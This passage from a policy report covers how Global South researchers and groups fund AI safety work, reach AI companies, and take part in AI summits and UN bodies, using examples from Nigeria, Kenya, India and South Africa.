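ILINA is based in Nairobi, but its grant goes to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives grants for groups that a funder cannot easily pay directly, and usually charges a fee. This gets money to small groups quickly, but a local institution could have kept the fee.

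### A year's budget in Cape Town

AI Safety South Africa ran a fellowship with several partners from January to April 2026, and its budget can be used to estimate what a small team would cost. The organisers budgeted $20,500 per fellow for three months, with 46% for stipends (about $3,140 a month) and 10% for accommodation. Permanent staff pay their own rent, so the budget below combines the two, for a total of about $45,900 a year per person.

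| Item | Annual cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Three researchers | $137,800 | Fellowship stipend plus accommodation |
| Annotators and translators | $12,000 | Assumption: 20 months of work at $600 a month |
| Travel | $12,300 | Fellowship rate |
| General overheads | $9,800 | Fellowship rate |
| Office | $4,900 | Fellowship rate |
| Compute | $4,900 | Fellowship rate |
| Fiscal sponsor | $16,900 | 8% of the total, as in the fellowship |
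| Reserve | $12,700 | 6% of the total, as in the fellowship |
| **Total** | **$211,300** | |

The pay figure is the least reliable because it is based on stipends for an international group of fellows, not South African salaries, and leaves out medical cover and other employment costs. Raising pay by 25% would bring the total to about $251,000. The compute budget would pay for about 27 studies of 18,000 answers each, at the $180 per study assumed earlier, but not for a single four-week run on rented chips.

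AI Safety South Africa's two grants, $117,000 and $134,000, would pay for this team for about 14 months, and ILINA's grants would pay for it for 21 months. These sums are small by the standards of AI safety funders. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant process is advertising two engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 each, so one of those engineers will earn more in a year than the whole Cape Town team costs.

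### Fast grants and slow grants

Teams can get small grants quickly. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now also makes grants, gives up to $20,000 after a 15-minute application and decides in five days on average. A group that wants to test a new model in Hausa within a month of its release, before the findings go out of date, needs funding that fast.

But the Cape Town team would need 11 such grants to get through a year, each with its own application and probably its own report. Researchers also start looking for other jobs well before a grant runs out. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 to the Cape Town fellowship on condition that its organisers raise another $35,000, though they expected the foundation to drop this requirement.

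The Ford Foundation's two years of core support are much better for keeping people. Core support pays for the organisation rather than a particular project, so the director can hire someone before knowing exactly which model they will test. The disadvantage is that applicants can wait months for a decision, and a team could lose its best engineer in that time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, closed applications for its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September.

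Long-term funding does not necessarily make a group independent. The Global Network Initiative reports that at a July 2026 meeting in Geneva, participants in one session called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the AI divide, and those in another recommended local funding for independence. Local funding would protect a group from the changing priorities of funders in California, but a group testing a government's health chatbot would not be independent if that government funded the work.

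It probably makes sense to pay salaries from multi-year grants and use fast grants for individual tests. A group that can get only fast grants should still take them, provided it publishes its test set and records so that others can continue the work if the group closes.

### How funders influence the questions

Funders influence research by choosing what to pay for, so they rarely need to tell researchers what to find. Coefficient Giving asked for AI governance proposals in six subject areas and said that AI could cause catastrophic harm within, for example, 15 years. According to a copy of the call on Granted AI, familiarity with the funder's outlook will probably improve an applicant's chances, though the funder expects many strong applicants to disagree with most of its staff. In Project Tailwind, a newer call for founders, Coefficient automatically filters out proposals unrelated to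 catastrophic risk.

That is a legitimate choice for a private foundation, but it would exclude the doctors in northern Nigeria who have a file of dangerous drug advice from a chatbot. They would have a better chance with the health foundations' programme, which might not fund tests of whether the same chatbot explains in Hausa how to culture a pathogen. Weak safety training in Hausa may cause both problems, yet a team could have to split its work on them between two funders.

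Some conditions concern what a group says in public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's administrators do not want to recommend money for work that would "foreseeably inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". They may well have meant abusive campaigns, but the wording is loose. A press-freedom group that has just called for a halt to all frontier AI might wonder whether it qualifies for funding, and might soften its next statement without anyone asking it to.

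Money from AI companies raises a more obvious difficulty. The Global Center on AI Governance has worked with Google on training for African data-protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google, and on a paper about cloud policy, in which Google has a commercial interest. It has also done research with Meta. None of this shows that either company influenced a finding. Company influence is more likely to keep a group from proposing certain studies, which is much harder to detect.

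The companies have jointly funded little outside research. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund had just over $10 million, and Manifund reports that it seems to be winding down. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the universities of Toronto and Illinois among the recipients. A larger pooled fund would be useful if companies paid in without choosing the projects. Until such a fund exists, a group that evaluates models should avoid depending on any company whose models it tests, and should insist on a written right to publish.

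Some funders have tried to deal with their own conflicts of interest. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient said in October 2026 that it and its partner Good Ventures would by default give away their shares in any AI company they invest in, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund.

Government funding can be cut for political reasons. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and Britain is cutting its aid budget from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. British and Canadian aid supports both of the Global Center's main projects as well as the African Hub, so one British budget decision could hurt much of Africa's work on AI governance. A group with a single large donor is at risk even while relations with that donor are good.

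### Fellowships and what comes after

More than 1,000 people applied for the Cape Town fellowship, which had money for six fellows and room for nine more. This is better evidence of demand for technical work than the Global Center's crowded policy courses, although the applicants came from all over the world, not only the Global South. The fellows work on topics such as the safety of several AI systems acting together, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon.

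The organisers want to supply researchers to South African universities, including Cape Town, Stellenbosch and the Witwatersrand. The programme can be judged by how many fellows take such jobs. The evidence so far comes from AI Safety South Africa's earlier activities. Its founder, Leo Hyams, is credited with helping at least ten people make major career moves into AI safety. They include a software engineer at BlueDot, a fellow at the training programme MATS, and people who have published papers at two leading AI conferences.

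These achievements are real, but they come from a fundraising page, where successes are more likely to appear. None of the posts it names is at an African institution, and BlueDot moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. Training programmes could show how typical these successes are by publishing where every member of a cohort works two years later, including those who left the field. Funders could pay for that follow-up at little cost.

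Location, as well as pay, gives researchers a reason to leave. All 15 open jobs at the OpenAI Foundation are in San Francisco. BlueDot is building a campus there for more than 200 people, and runs a five-day programme in the city where founders can win up to $200,000. BlueDot pays travel expenses, but a founder from Accra who cannot get an American visa still cannot attend.

Visa refusals also keep researchers out of conferences. In 2019 Canada refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, in Vancouver. The Cape Town organisers say they chose their location partly because of restrictive visa rules elsewhere, but they cite no refusal rate. Organisers of summits and conferences could measure the problem by publishing how many invited speakers applied for a visa and how many got one in time. The budget above allows each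 researcher about $4,100 a year for travel, and the team may lose much of that if a consulate refuses a visa after the flight is paid for.

English is a less visible barrier. Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation said at the Brookings event that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". The usual word, *seguridad*, also means security. A Peruvian team has to explain its work in a second language, using terms that may not match how people at home discuss the problem. Polishing the English with a chatbot can get a proposal rejected, because Project Tailwind also filters out proposals that appear AI-generated. Funders could accept proposals in Spanish, Portuguese or French and pay for the translation.

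### Researchers who leave

People who move abroad can still help the countries they left. Adan and Abungu have both argued for the South's interests while listing European universities as their affiliations. Someone inside a well-connected institution hears about new tests and consultations early and knows whom to contact. A Hausa speaker on an evaluation team at METR or Apollo Research could have more effect on a release decision than an institute in Kano.

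Remote work can provide some of the same access. At the Brookings event, the speaker on Southeast Asia was Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Kraprayoon argued that tests of how much AI helps cybercriminals should draw on the region's knowledge of its scam centres, where hundreds of thousands of people work. Evaluators elsewhere might miss a local question like this. But the credit and overheads go to the American employer, which received a grant of about $3 million from Open Philanthropy, eight times ILINA's grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

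The loss to local institutions is harder to see from abroad. A university that loses its only specialist in model evaluation also loses the person who would have supervised its next students in the field. Nicolás Wolovick's best students in Argentina leave regularly, and each departure makes staying less attractive for the next one. Emigrants also cannot do all of the work from London, because although they may keep their language, they no longer hear how patients in a particular clinic currently phrase their questions.

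Researchers who move abroad probably help most by getting questions onto an agenda, while those who stay help most by producing evidence year after year. Those who leave depend partly on those who stay, because an advocate at Oxford needs fresh results from Kampala to be convincing. Funders who pay for a researcher's move abroad should therefore consider paying for a replacement too. At Cape Town rates, a researcher earns about $46,000 a year, less than a quarter of the largest career grant BlueDot offers to one person.

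## Taking findings to the companies

The hypothetical doctors in northern Nigeria could take their file of dangerous drug advice in Hausa to an AI company by many routes. Usually the company alone decides what to do with such a file and owes the doctors no explanation. The last column of the table gives the highest of the four levels of participation that people from the Global South have clearly reached by each route.

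| Route | What outsiders provide | Who decides | Must the company reply? | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A demand, usually through a government | The companies that sign | Only as far as the text promises | Setting the agenda |
| Fault report | Prompts and answers that staff can repeat | The company | Usually, if the fault falls within the scheme | Being heard |
| Red-team network | Attempts to make a model misbehave | The company | No | Being heard |
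| Research credits | A plan for a study | The company | Only to the application | Being present |
| Joint or paid evaluation | Test questions and ratings | The company | As the agreement provides | Setting the agenda |
| Public-input exercise | Opinions and votes | The company | No | Being heard |
| Government purchase | Conditions in a tender | The buyer | Yes, if it wants the contract | No clear case yet |
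| Human rights due diligence | Complaints and advice | The company | In principle, but nobody enforces it | Being heard |
| Lawsuit | Evidence of harm to the claimant | A court | Yes | Being heard |

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, during the Delhi summit, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names nine signatories: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. *The Big Picture* (2026), a note by the consultancy The Asia Group, adds Amazon and Cohere. Neither list includes a Chinese company, so the commitments do not cover Qwen, one of the model families that clinics and start-ups can most easily afford to run.

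ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) gives the wording in some detail.

1. **Usage data.** By the next AI summit, the companies will publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data". They may do so directly or by contributing to international efforts. The purpose is to inform policy on jobs, skills and education.
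2. **Multilingual evaluation.** The companies will "evaluate multilingual capabilities on a subset of languages and cultural contexts". They keep "flexibility on the choice of tools, benchmarks", and of the AI systems they test. They will also work with "local ecosystems" on evaluations for underrepresented languages.

Only the promise on usage data has a deadline or requires the companies to publish anything. The promise on evaluation covers what a model can do in a language, not whether the model is safe. A company could keep that promise by checking that its model writes good Tamil, without publishing the results or testing the model in Hausa at all.

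Reactions depended on what people had hoped for. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, complained that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but the official outcome left them out. TIME likewise found no overt mention of earlier summits' work on AI risks.

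Even so, the promise on evaluation is the best evidence that people in the Global South have put a question on the companies' agenda. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the promise to years of research and advocacy by language technologists, academics and civil society. Co-author Jhalak Kakkar directs the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, so the group is partly describing its own success. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission was more specific at the launch of the Global South Network, saying that "Kalika from my team" had led the talks with the companies, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He presumably meant Kalika Bali, a language technologist who also worked on one of India's largest community-led evaluations. A specialist on a government's negotiating team may achieve more than one who writes to the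 companies.

The companies gave up little, though, because several were already doing this work. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presented a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture three months before the summit. Anthropic had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages, and it had a commercial reason to do so because India is its second-largest market. The companies have much less reason to test their models in a smaller language such as Igala.

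### What the signatories have published since

OpenAI has gone furthest in sharing usage data. It released figures on India in the week of the summit under Signals, a new programme that will publish data regularly, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). A larger release on 30 June, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), breaks use down by region, language and level of human development, and researchers can download the data. Relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, and more than half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English.

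In these data, the languages whose share of users has grown most are Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. OpenAI ranked only languages with at least a million active users, so a researcher who wants safety tests in Burmese can point out that, by the company's own count, at least a million people already use ChatGPT in it. The ranking doesn't help speakers of languages with fewer users. The June figures also cover only individual ChatGPT accounts, so they leave out patients who use a health chatbot that a clinic has built on an OpenAI model.

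Anthropic published its main usage figures for India in its *India Country Brief* (2026), three days before the commitments were announced. The brief drew on about a million conversations around the world and put India's share of Claude use at 5.8%. The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* reports that Anthropic later analysed more than 300,000 conversations from May 2026 and found that Claude emphasises different values in different languages. In Arabic, for example, it was warmer and used more polite phrasing. But the study covered Claude's 20 most-used languages, the ones least likely to be underrepresented.

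Microsoft's main contribution, a large evaluation in Indian languages, also began before the summit. *AfriGuard*, partly funded by Google's charitable arm, is close to what the second promise describes, although neither Google nor the researchers presented it as a response to the commitments. Cohere launched open-weight models for more than 70 languages at the summit, and Sarvam launched two that cover 22 Indian languages. A model still needs safety testing in each language it supports. Meta, Amazon and the other Indian signatories have until the Swiss summit in 2027 to publish their usage data.

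Nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep these commitments. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026), which is itself voluntary. Before the Swiss summit, a civil-society group could check fairly cheaply by asking every signatory which languages it has tested since February 2026, for which harms, and with what results. A table of the answers, including any refusals, would be more useful than another statement welcoming the commitments.

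### Writing the companies' tests

Some researchers in the Global South help write the tests that companies use. The best-documented example is Samiksha, an evaluation of AI models in 11 Indian languages. Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for language data, created it with Microsoft Research and the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit. In their paper *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues call it the first large-scale, community-driven evaluation of its kind.

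The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes how a team evaluated several AI models. The team first interviewed civil-society organisations with expertise in subjects such as health, education and farming about what people would ask a chatbot. Karya's workers then used the interviews to write more than 25,000 questions. The team put these to the models, and the workers compared the answers for clarity, relevance, accuracy and concision, making more than 100,000 judgments. Finally, the organisations checked a sample of the ratings.

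In one example, a woman tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She doesn't want to send him to jail but asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot replies in English that under a 2005 law she can complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate. The answer is legally correct and would pass most tests, and a reviewer who knew only the statute would mark it as a success. A helpline counsellor in Delhi would have answered in the woman's mixture of Hindi and English, offered a confidential helpline and asked whether she wanted to talk to someone first. Lawyers' groups would have added that a court can order the husband not to harm her without jailing him.

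Anthropic (2026) is building further tests with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, on subjects including farming and law. Two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, supply the experts. The company says the work will inform how it improves future models, and it intends to let others use the tests. People who know Indian courts and farms are therefore setting an agenda, by choosing questions that a frontier AI company plans to act on.

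It is less clear whether the answers have changed a model. The Collective Intelligence Project reports "signals from AI labs that this approach is useful" but names no change to a model. Anthropic says better training data improved its models, but that work began before these tests. The company could settle the matter by publishing how two successive versions of Claude scored on the new questions and what its engineers changed between them.

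The work also depends on the company's goodwill. A partner group that wants another contract has a reason to be tactful about bad results. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to tell the communities that helped what has improved and by how much. A group can ask for both in its contract, before it hands over its questions.

### Why the companies test so few languages

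Natasha Crampton of Microsoft had Samiksha in mind as an example when she spoke of needing evaluations for thousands of languages and millions of cultural settings. She did not say how anyone could do such work on that scale.

Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, suggests full testing for a group of priority languages, basic testing for some others, and a "minimum safety floor" for languages with little data. Companies would choose the priority languages partly by the number of speakers and the presence of people likely to misuse the model. The Forum suggests covering more languages when testing for attempts to get round safeguards, because an attacker can pick any language, however few people speak it.

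Some rationing is unavoidable, but the cost of ratings does not justify stopping at 20 languages. Samiksha has about 9,100 judgments per language, which would take about 760 hours at five minutes each. At the wage assumed earlier, $600 a month or about $3.75 an hour, that would cost roughly $2,800 per language, or $2.8 million for a thousand languages. By comparison, Nolan reports that Microsoft expects to invest $50 billion in the Global South by 2030.

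The full cost would be many times higher, because this sum excludes interviews, engineers and managers, and because there may not be a thousand good partner organisations. Companies cannot test millions of cultural settings, but a company that tests 20 languages could afford to test 200, and Crampton's argument does not explain why it hasn't.

### Reporting a fault

Outsiders can report faults without a contract. Software companies have long paid strangers who find security holes, and AI companies have copied the practice, but their schemes were slow to cover the content of models' answers. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with that content and sent people to a separate form to report them. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a model to answer many forbidden questions, in areas such as biological weapons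 and cyberattacks.

Neither scheme would have covered the file of Hausa drug doses. The doctors had asked ordinary questions and received bad answers, without breaking into anything or tricking the model. They could still use the feedback form, but they would have no right to a reply and no way of knowing whether anyone who reads Hausa had seen the file. A company could fix this cheaply by accepting reports of dangerous answers to ordinary questions in any language and giving each report a reference number and a date for a decision.

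Red-team networks let outsiders test models before release. OpenAI hired about 50 people to test GPT-4, and the Financial Times reported in April 2023 that the only African among them was Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Kenya. Gollo found that the model sometimes gave prejudiced answers about particular groups, as though a white person were talking to him. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could still show bias, but there is no public record that Gollo's comments led to any change.

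OpenAI advertised a standing Red Teaming Network later that year and invited applications from many countries and professions. Members are paid, which makes the network attractive to individual experts. It is of limited use to a movement, though, because members usually work under confidentiality agreements and may be unable to tell anyone which faults they reported or whether the company ignored them.

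Research credits give researchers more freedom but less influence. Researchers can publish what they find, but the company has no duty to read it. OpenAI has offered approved researchers up to $1,000 of free use, and Anthropic has a similar scheme for safety research. At the $180 per study assumed earlier, $1,000 would pay for five studies of 18,000 answers each. Bhatia and colleagues add that such schemes let companies select their own evaluators. They want firms to promise not to threaten legal action against people who test models in good faith, as many already promise security researchers. That promise might be worth more than the credits to a university in Dhaka without a lawyer.

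A fault report is more likely to work if the company would find it awkward to ignore. The doctors could tell the company it has 60 days to respond before they send their findings to Nigeria's drug regulator and to an outside evaluator that works with the company. Security researchers use deadlines this way.

### Asking the public

In 2023 two companies tried asking ordinary people how AI should behave. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The winners included Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, and Ubuntu-AI, which worked with African artists. Each team recruited its own participants, so there was no single sample. OpenAI concluded in January 2024 that the teams had struggled to reach people across the digital divide, and that this could skew the results.

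Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, was more tightly designed. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. It then trained one small model on this list and another on its own list. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The models performed equally well on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and disability.

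All the participants were Americans. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research. Outsiders can rarely trace the public's answers into a commercial model, as they can here. By the standard of the four levels, the participants changed a decision, although they had no power to insist on it. The new principle also applied to Claude's users in Kenya and Brazil, who had no vote on it.

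OpenAI later surveyed a more international group about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The survey, published in August 2025, covered more than 1,000 people around the world. Respondents agreed with most of the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. But changing the document does not directly change a model, and OpenAI chose which disagreements to accept. The published changes also don't show whether people in poorer countries wanted different things from other respondents.

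The Collective Intelligence Project now runs the broadest regular exercise, Global Dialogues. In each round, it asks roughly 1,000 people in about 70 countries what they want and fear from AI. That averages 14 people per country, which is far too few to represent Kenya or Peru, but the full sample can reveal an opinion that is common nearly everywhere. Companies don't commission the rounds or promise to act on them, so the answers are more independent but easier for companies to ignore. No company is known to have changed a model because of a round.

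All these exercises are better at collecting people's values than at finding faults in AI models. A survey can establish that people want honest medical advice, but if a model gives the wrong dose when answering in Hausa, only respondents with medical training who had asked it that question would notice. The exercises also seldom let the public choose the topic.

### Making unsafe products expensive

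Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant blamed "a lack of imagination" as well as the missing penalty for unsafe products, because the people who know the settings where AI systems go wrong are not the ones building them. The routes described so far help builders learn about those settings, but they do little about the missing penalty, which would have to come from a customer, a regulator or a court.

Anthropic says that Cognizant, Banifatemi's employer, is deploying Claude to 350,000 employees. If Cognizant made its next contract with Anthropic depend on a test in Tamil or Kannada, it would probably get a faster response than most governments could. Campaigners have paid little attention to large corporate customers like this, perhaps because these customers are themselves technology companies.

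Governments are the other large customers. The Global South Network's procurement project aims to use government purchasing to "shape markets", and the UN human rights office's July 2026 meeting on Asian start-ups also called for public purchasing that respects human rights. Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants a chatbot for pregnant women. Its tender could require every bidder's chatbot to take a secret test, written by midwives in Kiswahili and Sheng, and rule out any that misses more than 2% of emergencies. The winning chatbot would have to pass again each time its underlying model changed.

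The bidder would probably be a local firm that rents a model from a frontier company such as Google or OpenAI. The frontier company would still face some pressure, because the local firm can switch to whichever model passes, and a company that lost several such customers would have a commercial reason to find out why.

For this to work, officials must understand the results. Bhatia and colleagues cite the researcher Roya Pakzad, who recommends presenting evaluations so that people without technical training can use them when deciding what to buy. At the summit, India published 170 examples of AI in use in six fields, including health, farming and education. The Asia Group reads these as a guide to what the government may buy next, so evaluators could start writing tests for those uses now, before the tenders appear.

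Political pressure works against using procurement to improve safety. The United States and India agreed at the summit to favour rules that put growth ahead of restriction. A ministry may also prefer a cheap product to a safe one, or have no say because a donor has chosen the supplier. Procurement is a promising idea, but so far there is no clear case of a Southern government's test changing a frontier model.

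### Human rights due diligence

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a company should look for harm that its products may do to people, consult those affected, act on what it finds and report on it. This is called human rights due diligence. The company should also offer people a way to complain. A company that accepts the principles should therefore reply to the Nigerian doctors, but the principles are not law, and the doctors could not make it answer.

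The UN human rights office advises technology companies on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights through its B-Tech project. In Geneva in July 2026, it started new work on the design of AI products with Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy whose members are companies. According to the Global Network Initiative, the aim is to give product teams practical tools and to help civil society take part during design. Participants wanted technical specifications to include human rights requirements. They also wanted designers to treat a test as scientifically valid only if its data are representative, an argument that may persuade engineers who are unmoved by rights claims. A guide is due in early 2027.

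The work concentrates on products that other firms build on foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier companies train. It could help with a Malawian health chatbot, but it will have less effect on how OpenAI or Google trains the underlying model. At a session on the same day, participants complained that outsiders rarely see how their comments affect AI governance. The B-Tech project could set an example by publishing, alongside its guide, a list of the comments it received and what it did with each.

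### Kenya's data workers

People who label data for AI companies have put more direct pressure on them than most researchers have. In November 2021 OpenAI began sending text to Sama, an outsourcing company with workers in Nairobi, to build a filter for toxic language. The journalist Billy Perrigo revealed the details in January 2023. Workers read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide, and took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Several workers said the material had scarred them. Sama said it had offered counselling. It ended the work in February 2022, eight months early.

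The workers on that contract helped to make ChatGPT safer for everyone else, and they were among the first people harmed by AI safety work. In May 2023, more than 150 workers who had labelled or moderated content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. In July, four of the workers from the ChatGPT contract petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their conditions and regulate the outsourcing of such work. Kenyan data labellers have since set up their own association.

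The court cases that went furthest concern Facebook moderation rather than AI training, although Sama was the contractor for both. Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022. He alleged exploitation and said that Sama had dismissed him for organising his colleagues. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators brought a second case. Sama was making them redundant as it gave up content moderation, and they alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta's new contractor had blacklisted them. Settlement talks collapsed that October. According to filings that became public in December 2024, a Nairobi psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them.

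Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. The labour court disagreed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases. The judges decided only that the cases could go ahead, not that Meta had done anything wrong. Their ruling matters to AI companies because they use the same kind of contractor and could previously have hoped that doing so would shield them from such lawsuits.

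Unlike the voluntary routes, a court can compel a company to reply. But lawsuits are slow, and claimants must show that they were personally harmed, so they suit injured workers better than researchers who have collected bad answers from AI models. Lawsuits can also backfire. Companies may move the work to a country with weaker courts, and in late 2024 Kenyan legislators considered a bill that would have made the outsourcing firm, rather than its foreign client, liable for such claims.

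The workers have asked mainly for better pay, mental health care and the right to organise. They could also provide safety evidence, since someone who rates thousands of a model's answers in Kiswahili sees its failures before almost anyone outside the company. Confidentiality agreements usually prevent them from telling anyone, but a union could bargain for an exception that lets its members report dangerous answers to a safety institute or an accredited evaluator without losing their jobs.

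## Taking part in summits and United Nations bodies

Governments rather than companies decide who can take part in AI summits and United Nations (UN) bodies and what goes into the final text. The hypothetical doctors in northern Nigeria could try to take their file of bad drug advice in Hausa to five such forums, but they would get into only some of them.

| Forum | Who gets in | What outsiders can influence | Clearest effect of Southern participation so far |
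|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Whoever the host government admits | Working groups beforehand, side events | Companies promised in Delhi to evaluate more languages |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Government bodies | Joint tests, through a member government | A safety test in Kiswahili |
| International AI Safety Report | Writers, plus advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | The evidence it covers | No clear case |
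| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | The evidence it covers | Southern researchers help write a report for every government |
| UN Global Dialogue | All governments; others must register | Written submissions, panels, leadership of a theme | Far more Southern governments and submissions than earlier forums had |

### From Bletchley to Delhi

Summits have let in more people each time since Seoul, but civil society has gained little say over the results. The Bletchley summit in November 2023 had about 100 participants, few of them from civil society. The Seoul summit in May 2024 was a smaller follow-up where governments and companies agreed the main texts. For the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts set up a steering committee and working groups that included civil society. According to Tech Policy Press, their impact varied, and access to the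 main summit was still restricted.

The Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first that people could attend without an invitation. India's government set up working groups and expert groups beforehand, and it accredited events that other organisations ran. Rwanda co-chaired the working group on human capital. Civil-society sessions took place both in the main programme and around it, and MAP-AI's satellite event drew more than 400 people.

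The summit's organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. The organisers of MAP-AI wrote afterwards that the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, pointed out that the summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that she said this on the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a far-off room in the last session of the last day.

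Civil society lost publicity and contacts by being shut out of the leaders' day, but attending would not have given it a chance to change the declaration, because governments had already settled the wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. The adopted text matches it almost word for word, apart from corrections to spelling and grammar.

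Anyone who wanted to change the declaration therefore had to reach a government or a working group by January. The declaration "takes note of" several voluntary products, including principles for retraining workers and a guide to developing an AI workforce. These match the subject of the working group that Rwanda co-chaired, so joining a working group probably gave participants more influence than speaking on a panel.

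The summits also have no permanent secretariat, and nobody tracks whether governments keep their promises from one summit to the next. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only during the Delhi summit. A small organisation that has learned how one host works has to start again with the next.

### How many people went to Delhi, and who signed

The attendance figures differ mainly because officials gave them at different times. On 20 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that more than 500,000 people had visited the exhibition, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). NeGD, a division of the IT ministry, gives a figure of about 600,000 for the whole event, which ran until 21 February, in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. An extra day with 100,000 visitors would explain the difference.

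These attendance figures are not much use for comparing the summits, because most of Delhi's 600,000 were visitors to a trade fair, whereas Bletchley's 100 were conference delegates. The number of national delegations is a better measure of who took part in the diplomacy, and more than 100 countries sent delegations to Delhi.

By 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The 88 "countries" that Research ICT Africa counted were therefore 86 countries and two organisations.

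Research ICT Africa also puts 75% of the signatories in the Global South and 35% in the Global North, which adds up to 110%. By UN Trade and Development's definition, 47 of the 90 countries on the final list (52%), including China, are in the Global South.

In *India AI Impact Summit*, an article for the African policy group CIPESA, Nalwoga sharply criticises how Africa was represented. Only two African heads of state attended the summit, from Mauritius and Seychelles, along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Nalwoga adds that the organisers largely sidelined African campaigners, academics and business leaders, and that of the 92 countries that attended, "only 11" African countries endorsed the declaration.

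The official list has 12 African countries: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. An earlier list of 89 entries, in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the same 12, so a late signature does not explain the difference. The figure of 92 is the number of endorsements, not of countries that attended.

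Correcting the figure barely weakens Nalwoga's complaint. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries (22%) endorsed the declaration, compared with 78 of the other 139 UN members (56%). Nigeria, South Africa and Ghana did not endorse it, nor did Togo, which had sent a minister. Nalwoga suspects that India consulted African governments too little or that the agenda did not match their priorities. Fear of obligations is unlikely to be the reason, since the declaration contains almost none.

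### Is Kenya still alone among the safety institutes?

The international network of AI safety institutes is for governments, so a university or rights group can contribute only through a member. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul statement that led to the network: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Kenya joined later. In February 2026 Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, believed it was the only member from the global South, which is right only if Singapore, a member from the start, does not count as part of the South. There is no clear sign that another Southern country has joined since.

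If Kenya were not a member, the network might not have included Kiswahili in its test of ten languages, and it would have had more trouble catching the automatic judge's mistake in that language. Nigeria is not a member, so nobody in the network has a particular reason to propose testing Hausa.

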